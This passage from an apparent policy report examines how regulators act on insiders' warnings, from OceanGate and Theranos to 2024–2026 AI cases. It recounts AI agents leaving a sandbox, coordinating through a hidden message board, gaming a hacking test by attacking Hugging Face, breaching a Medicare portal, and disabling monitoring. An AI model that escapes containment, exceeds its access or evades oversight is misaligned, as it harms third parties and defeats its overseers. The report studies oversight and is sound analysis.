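| OceanGate | 6 February 2018 | No intervention before the implosion on 18 June 2023 | More than five years without action | Five deaths |
| Abbott | 19 February 2021, then 21 October 2021 | Recall and halt on 17 February 2022 | 363 days from the first complaint, 119 from the second | Four infants ill, two of whom died, with no proven link to the plant |
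| Theranos | March 2014 (New York), then 19 September 2015 (CMS) | Sanctions on 7 July 2016 | More than two years from the first complaint, 292 days from the second | More than two years of unreliable tests |
| Millstone | By 1994, then a formal petition in August 1995 | NRC set conditions for restarting in December 1995 | About four months from the petition | No known injuries |

None of these responses would be fast enough for an AI model six weeks from launch. Even the quickest, at Millstone, followed a much longer period in which officials knew about the problem and did not act.

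### Orders that take effect at once

Some American regulators can act within hours because the law lets them stop an activity first and argue about it afterwards.

Mining law goes furthest in requiring regulators to act on insiders' warnings. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, the miners' representative, or a miner where there is no representative, can obtain an immediate inspection by giving the government signed notice of a violation or an imminent danger. They need reasonable grounds to believe the violation or danger exists, and inspectors must come as soon as possible. The mine's operator receives a copy of the notice without the miner's name.

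If the inspector finds an imminent danger, they must order everybody out of the affected area, apart from people needed to fix the problem. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before somebody can remove it. The inspector does not need a judge's permission or proof that the operator broke a rule. The operator can challenge the order before an independent commission within 30 days, but the area stays closed until an inspector decides that the danger has gone.

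The act also requires the operator to pay miners for the rest of the shift they lose, so a miner who reports a danger doesn't immediately cost colleagues their wages. Employees of AI companies could lose much more if a delayed launch lowered the value of their shares, and no comparable rule would compensate them.

Regulators that can halt operations may still fail to prevent harm. In 2009 inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders for serious violations at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Each order covered a particular violation, and the company could resume work in that area once it had fixed the problem. Staff also warned people underground when inspectors arrived. In April 2010 an explosion at the mine killed 29 miners. An AI regulator could have the same difficulty if it halts one model after another and the developer fixes the filter each time but never improves its testing.

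The NRC has a more flexible power. It can make an order to a nuclear plant effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that a violation was wilful. The company can demand a hearing and ask the judges to lift the order in the meantime. To get the order lifted, it has to show that the order rests on mere suspicion, unfounded allegations or error rather than adequate evidence. Adequate evidence is a fairly low standard, similar to the probable cause police need for a search.

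In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission heard that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. It investigated and, about a week later, on 31 March, ordered the plant to shut down. Neither reactor ran again until 1989. Officials could act without estimating the chance of an accident because everyone could agree that operators should not sleep on duty.

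OSHA's test for imminent danger is almost the same as the one in mining law. A danger qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. But OSHA needs a federal judge to issue the order, and the employer can contest the evidence before any order lasting more than five days. If the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily refuses to ask for an order, workers at risk can sue to make the department act, so insiders have some recourse when the regulator ignores them.

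Inspectors from California's workplace regulator don't need to go to court before forbidding people to use a machine or enter a place that presents an imminent hazard to employees. The employer can have a hearing within 24 hours of asking for one. The rule protects employees at work, so it would not cover an AI model that helps a stranger build a weapon. But California, where most leading AI developers are based, already accepts that an inspector may act first if the company gets a very quick review.

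The mining standard probably wouldn't let officials act in the safety engineer's case, because they could not say that they reasonably expected mass deaths. An NRC-style standard would work better, since her test results could be adequate evidence that the filter didn't work. But "public interest" could justify almost anything, so legislators could limit the power by listing the facts that officials must establish, setting an expiry date and guaranteeing a hearing within days.

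### Five features that make early action easier

The agencies in these cases had different advantages, depending on the law and the industry. AI regulators have some of those advantages, but mostly in Europe.

| Feature | OceanGate | Abbott | Theranos | Millstone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A licence officials can withdraw | None held | A registration that the FDA can suspend | Yes | Yes | No, though the EU can restrict a model's sale |
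| Inspectors with standing access | No | Yes, usually one visit a year | Yes, in periodic inspections | Yes, stationed at the plant | No, though the EU can demand access to evaluate a model |
| A written standard | Yes, but OceanGate operated outside it | Yes, though vague on Cronobacter | Yes | Yes, in detail | Partly, through general duties and companies' own frameworks |
| Clear jurisdiction | No | Yes | Yes, at the federal level | Yes | Mostly no in the US; yes in the EU, with disputes about unreleased models |
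| A harm that repeats | No | Yes, if the formula was contaminated | Yes | The violation did; an accident might not | For some harms, such as fraud |

Regulators can stop a company more easily when it needs a licence to keep operating. Theranos lost its business when it lost its certificate, and Northeast Utilities could not run a reactor until the NRC was satisfied. No American agency licenses frontier AI models.

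Standing access saves officials the time of negotiating entry and helps hide the informant. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that OSHA needs a warrant if an employer refuses entry, but in 1981 it allowed mine inspectors to enter without one, partly because Congress had laid down a regular programme of inspections for a dangerous industry. Legislators who wanted AI inspectors to have similar access would need to specify an inspection programme just as clearly. Access alone is not enough, since the NRC already had inspectors stationed at Millstone while workers were moving too much fuel.

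An insider's warning is easier to prove when a written standard exists, because the insider can show that the company isn't meeting it. Erika Cheung's complaint about Theranos led inspectors to missing quality controls, and George Galatis could compare the Millstone nuclear plant with its own safety documents. David Lochridge had the much harder task of convincing people that OceanGate's new kind of submersible hull might fail. An insider at a frontier AI company would be in a position closer to Lochridge's, because engineers disagree about which tests show that a model is too dangerous to release, and companies write most of the specific thresholds themselves. The U.S. Coast Guard recommended a team of experts who could travel to help local inspectors with novel vessels, and an AI regulator could use a similar team while standards are still developing.

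Clear jurisdiction matters most in the first days. Lochridge complained to an agency that could protect his job but not inspect the hull, and Shultz wrote to a state that did not supervise the laboratory. An AI engineer could easily make the same mistake, since a state attorney general, a federal commission and a European regulator might each have part of the necessary authority. But Abbott's worker reached the right agency twice and still waited almost a year, so a single responsible office helps only if its staff read the reports they receive.

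A slow regulator can still do some good when a harm repeats. If CMS had acted sooner, fewer Theranos customers would have received unreliable results. But a submersible's first implosion kills everyone inside, so officials had no smaller disaster to learn from. AI poses both kinds of danger, with fraud closer to the unreliable tests and the theft of a model's weights closer to the implosion.

We can't tell from four cases which feature matters most, and several of the features tend to occur together. Regulated industries that require licences, for example, usually also have inspectors and written rules. Nor do these features guarantee that a regulator will act quickly. In the Abbott case, the FDA had most of them and still lost months to an archived email, undelivered letters and a postponed visit.

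### The warnings that nobody writes about

These histories exist because something made the cases worth investigating. Five people died aboard the submersible Titan, parents across the United States could not find infant formula, and Theranos became one of the best-known frauds in Silicon Valley. If an inspector had quietly persuaded OceanGate to abandon Titan's first hull in 2018, nobody would have written a report of more than 300 pages about it.

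Public inquiries alone could give a badly misleading picture of insiders' warnings and how regulators handle them. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings, of which 100 describe dangers that will cause serious harm unless officials act and 900 describe something less serious. Officials remove 80 of the 100 serious dangers in time, and five of the remaining 20 become disasters large enough for a public inquiry. Someone relying on the inquiries would find five accurate warnings and five failures to act, and might conclude that insiders are always right and regulators always fail.

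The bias therefore makes regulators look worse, and whistleblowers more reliable, than they are. It can also make an ordinary mistake look systemic. When investigators searched the Coast Guard official's email, they found that other OSHA messages, sent before and after the one about OceanGate, had arrived and gone to the right person. Nobody would have looked for those messages if Titan had not imploded.

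The two warnings that led to a halt are also unusual because journalists were involved in both. A Wall Street Journal reporter had contacted Cheung before she wrote to CMS, and the newspaper published its first exposé of Theranos during the inspection. Time magazine put Galatis on its cover in March 1996, between the closures of Millstone's second and third reactors. Publicity may have made the agencies more thorough or less willing to compromise. Without press coverage, an AI engineer's warning might get a weaker response.

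A fairer sample would start with all the warnings an agency receives, whether or not anything happened next. The Labor Department's auditors did something similar on a small scale when they randomly sampled OSHA cases. Their results are less dramatic than these histories but are better evidence of what usually happens.

OceanGate's records contain a warning that seems to have worked. In the spring of 2019, a year after Lochridge lost his job, the company's director of engineering refused to approve the first hull for dives to the Titanic because it was flexing too much. Rush agreed to more test dives. On 29 May, a pilot inspecting behind the lining found a crack more than a metre long. The Titanic trips planned for that summer did not take place, and Rush fired the director of engineering in July.

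## What regulators did in AI cases from 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026, no regulator was publicly known to have acted on an employee's protected report to stop an AI company from doing something dangerous. This is weak evidence that regulators can't do so, because California's protections were less than a year old and most reports are confidential. But several insiders spoke publicly between 2024 and 2026, and officials' response to an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company shows how quickly they acted once a danger was public.

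### What happened when insiders spoke up

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections, which focus on illegal activity, were inadequate because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

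The letter described dangers in general terms, so it gave officials nothing specific to investigate. California's legislators later addressed part of the signatories' complaint by protecting some reports of dangers that break no law.

A month after the letter, a complaint by OpenAI insiders to the SEC became public. They alleged that the company's confidentiality agreements required employees to get its permission before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators, and that it published its whistleblowing policy that October. The policy sent reports through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

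The SEC had a clear rule to enforce, which bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private company like OpenAI, $225,000 for making departing employees waive whistleblower rewards. But more than two years after the complaint about OpenAI became public, the SEC is not known to have acted on it. The agency may have investigated and found too little to act on, or it may still be investigating. The only visible change came from OpenAI after bad publicity, and it may have made reporting easier but didn't make any model safer.

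In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first known public complaint under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said the company had not used those safeguards.

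OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. However, it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). An employee who had seen those tests could have helped officials much more than a watchdog arguing from published documents.

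California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no outcome was publicly known by early December. OpenAI had already released the model, so officials could at best have interrupted any harm it was causing. The complaint might still have been useful as a reason to examine how OpenAI chooses safeguards for models with strong hacking skills, because agents using later models attacked another company five months afterwards. But those agents were in an internal test with safeguards deliberately switched off, so enforcing the Midas Project's reading of the framework might not have prevented the attack.

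Other insiders went to journalists. When Reuters revealed the takeover of the German wiki in September 2026, unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but this does not fully address the accusation about executives.

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers dispute this and say they don't believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators examining the July attack. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.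 Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. These details come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch and two other critics of the dismissals, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

None of the three is publicly known to have contacted a regulator. The dispute still matters to regulators because they have few experts of their own and depend partly on what independent evaluators publish. SB 53 doesn't list evaluators among the people to whom an employee can make a protected report. If employees believe they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly with an evaluator, evaluators will learn less, and so will the officials who read their findings.

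Regulators may well have received reports that the public doesn't know about, because California keeps reports under SB 53 confidential, and the SEC and the EU's AI Office protect their informants' identities. An official might have persuaded a developer to fix a problem after a tip without anyone else finding out. The known cases therefore can't show how often reports succeed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

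The July 2026 attack is the fullest available test of what officials do once they know about a danger, though they learned about it from an incident rather than a protected report.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without human direction, in an isolated environment (a sandbox) with no route to the open internet. Hundreds of the agents got out and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They obtained passwords and other credentials, and a limited amount of private data.

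According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had started weeks earlier, in May, when agents began leaving messages for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages. By late May some had used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden, and an internal team had noticed both the messages and the access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI recounts in its technical report that the staff who responded worked out that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the test did not have to stop.

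On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without OpenAI's help. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what its agents had done, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. Officials therefore first heard of the attack from the victim, before OpenAI could have reported it.

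| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and advise that the test need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests | 4 before |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 0 to 2 |
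| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents and blocks the test | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the model mainly responsible | 14 |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI | 23 |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | 44 |
| By 6 September | News reports reveal California's investigation | 57 |
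| End of September | California serves a subpoena | About 80 |
| 16 November | California sues | 128 |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The staff who investigated the June alert did know about the board, but the information did not reach those leaders.

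OpenAI also hired METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse what had happened. Fortune reported that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the signs that staff had noticed in May and June. OpenAI published the May and June dates itself, but no independent investigator is known to have examined why the company let the tests continue. An employee who was there could tell officials a lot about that.

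### From a letter to a lawsuit

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack to California because nobody had been killed or injured, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, later said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Politico, as cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state may therefore have responded sooner than the dates of its formal steps suggest.

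The attorneys general of 15 other states, including Iowa, were the first to act publicly. In a letter of 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), they asked OpenAI to stop the risky hacking tests until it showed that it could run them safely. They also demanded that it preserve its records and not punish any employee for protected whistleblowing. The letter couldn't compel OpenAI to stop, and the company had already blocked the test two weeks earlier, but the request may have made it more cautious about restarting.

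The letter also shows how insiders' knowledge can reach officials without a formal report. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company ran so many tests at once that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Reuters published the article on 24 July, and ten days later the attorneys general cited it in their demand to argue that OpenAI had ignored red flags. But the attorneys general couldn't question the four people or ask them for documents, and someone who talks to a journalist doesn't have the legal protection that a report to Bonta's office might bring.

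Alabama went further than the letter and demanded answers under subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). About five weeks later, California served a subpoena as part of a broader investigation of incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI had admitted its role about 70 days before California's subpoena.

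California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the older laws that seemed most likely to help him stop a dangerous model. It alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the company broke the unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards.

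According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it kept strict control, then tested its models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, despite knowing that they could be destructive and deceptive. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI's own dates support the claim that it missed warning signs. Proving that it ignored them would require evidence of what particular people understood at the time, and a witness from inside the company would be most valuable on that point.

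The state's complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's account, Hugging Face told the company days after the attack. The technical report says that OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that the two companies matched their evidence the next day. In both accounts, the attack had been over for almost a week when OpenAI found out.

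The state says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming, but it means little without details of each case, because it could include anything from a brief visit to a forbidden website to a serious break-in. The state alleges that the company refused to provide those details and answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is true, California had spent months investigating one of the best-known AI incidents and still couldn't get the basic facts from the company. A protected report could have helped a great deal, because an employee can tell officials which records exist and what to ask for.

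Bonta wants an injunction ordering OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance and change its practices. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order for the company to give up profits from the conduct, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The injunction matters most for safety because a judge could use it to set conditions on future tests, such as better isolation or constant monitoring.

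The complaint's caption does not list SB 53, which allows only fines. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, through the unfair competition law, if the internal policies OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published safety framework.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the company said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, because Anthropic has also disclosed that a model escaped from containment. But that supports rules covering every developer more than it supports leaving OpenAI's tests alone.

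The lawsuit doesn't show that California could have obtained an injunction before the attack. Bonta can now cite a victim and dozens of admitted losses of control, which make another incident much easier to predict. In June, an official with a single employee's report would have had to persuade a judge that agents leaving each other notes were about to attack someone.

### Federal, European and Australian responses

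On 30 September the FTC opened an inquiry into the risks that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pose to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms*). Semafor called it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents. The inquiry began 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It allows the FTC to collect information but does not require the companies to stop any activity.

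Other federal officials may have had more influence earlier on. In late July, OpenAI was seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Whatever the legal force of that approval, a company that wants it has a strong reason to answer officials' questions. An employee who doubted the company's controls could have had more effect by reaching those officials before they decided than by giving evidence for a November lawsuit.

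The European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models when the attack occurred, because that power began on 2 August. Even with a perfect warning in June, it would have had no authority to order anything. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

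The Commission had held its new powers for four months without opening a formal investigation. The dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing may have made the Commission cautious. But it can demand information and evaluate a model without settling every legal question first, so the uncertainty justifies only part of the delay.

The Australian government could not respond promptly when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June, because it learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's staff had recognised it and told Australia at the time, officials in at least one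 country would have known in June that the company's agents could escape.

### Did any official action prevent harm?

No official action prevented or interrupted the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, and OpenAI then shut down the test and the model. Officials' later actions were mostly steps towards accountability, although some could prevent future incidents.

| Official action | Effect by early December 2026 | Kind of action |
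|---|---|---|
| US order restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models, June | Anthropic shut both models off for all customers | Prevention, if nobody had yet misused them |
| Letter from 15 state attorneys general | Asked OpenAI to stop tests that it had already stopped | An attempt to prevent another attack |
| Alabama's and California's subpoenas | Sought evidence, which California says OpenAI largely withheld | After-the-fact accountability |
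| California's lawsuit | No known court order yet | Accountability through penalties; prevention of later attacks if a judge grants an injunction |
| FTC inquiry | Began gathering information | Too early to say |
| European Commission's requests | Gathered information; formal investigations planned | Accountability so far, with a power to prevent later harm |
| Australia's response to the Medicare breach | Public criticism and plans for tighter rules | Accountability, with possible prevention through new rules |

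Accountability and prevention are less distinct for a danger that can recur than for a submersible that can implode only once. OpenAI has admitted dozens of losses of control, so an injunction that comes too late for Hugging Face could still protect the next company, though how much depends on when it comes. The judge in California's case against Uber and Lyft ruled after 97 days. At that pace, an order against OpenAI would come on 21 February 2027. METR's estimate of how fast AI abilities grow implies that models could by then handle tasks more than four times as long as those they could handle in July.

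The American export order in June is the clearest example of officials acting quickly against an AI model, though it is not known whether an insider helped them.

### When a report could have changed the outcome

If a member of the team that noticed the forbidden internet access in late May had called the California hotline, officials would have had more than six weeks to respond. That is less than half the 97 days the Uber injunction took, but plenty of time to ask OpenAI what its agents were doing on the internet. The company might have discovered the message board while preparing its answer.

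It isn't clear that SB 53 would have protected that caller. In May the agents were fetching files and leaving notes, and few people would have described that as a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The caller would have been safer alleging that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework or lying about how well it contained its models.

By 27 June the evidence was stronger, but only 14 days were left. Staff knew that agents were coordinating through a service not meant for that. Bonta could have asked a court for a temporary restraining order on the same grounds he used in November, but he would have had to explain an obscure technical problem to a judge while OpenAI's own responders were saying the test could continue. Asking OpenAI to pause the test while it investigated would have been more likely to succeed than a lawsuit.

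The best chance to intervene was probably 5 to 7 July. OpenAI had already taken the service offline, so someone only had to persuade it to wait a little longer. If someone had combined what one team saw in May with what other staff found in June, the company might have kept the tests closed until it understood how the agents were communicating. To help, a regulator would have had to receive the report, understand it and reach the right executive within about two days.

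A colleague could have done the same with one message. OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt releases, might also have helped. Although this was an internal test, executives would probably have listened if the committee had asked them to wait. A regulator could have made an intervention more likely by requiring OpenAI beforehand to report every sign of escape to one person with authority to stop a test. OpenAI has since promised a similar procedure.

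Waiting would probably have cost little. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a two-week pause would have cost $2 million and removed 80% of the risk of an attack like this one, which does $50 million of damage. The pause would have been worthwhile if the chance of an attack was more than 5%. Pausing an internal test also costs far less than delaying a commercial launch, so officials could justify asking for it on weaker evidence.

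All of this relies on hindsight. The specialists who saw the signs in May and June had full access to the systems and did not treat the signs as an emergency. Protection from retaliation helps only if someone recognises the danger, and there is no public evidence that any OpenAI employee predicted the attack and kept silent out of fear.

Reports made after the attack were more likely to be useful. The employees who knew about the German wiki had weeks to tell Bonta's office, which was just starting its investigation and could have asked OpenAI about other incidents. Anyone at OpenAI who knew about the Medicare breach could have told the state or a federal authority, which could have alerted Australia. Other victims could then have checked their systems sooner, though neither report would have undone the damage.

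### The release that OpenAI stopped itself

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

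This resembles the case of the safety engineer whose model fails a test a few weeks before launch, except that here the executives accepted the result. As far as anyone has disclosed, no regulator was involved in the decision. OpenAI already had the results, understood them and could stop the release itself, while an agency would first have had to obtain the results, interpret them and satisfy a judge.

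Regulators may still have influenced OpenAI's decision. At least two states were investigating the company by then, and another incident would have strengthened their cases. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to avoid another incident. If the investigations contributed, they had a preventive effect that doesn't appear in any official record, but we can't tell from a single decision whether the company acted out of fear of regulators, fear of bad publicity, or a sincere commitment to safety.

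Relying on this kind of restraint would be risky. In June, OpenAI staff had let a test continue after seeing agents misuse the company's systems, and the company became stricter only after a public disaster. Shelving a release also does not affect the models that a company uses internally. Boone, citing the complaint, reports that in October, days after the decision about Astra, OpenAI disclosed that some of its internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled the monitoring meant to supervise them.
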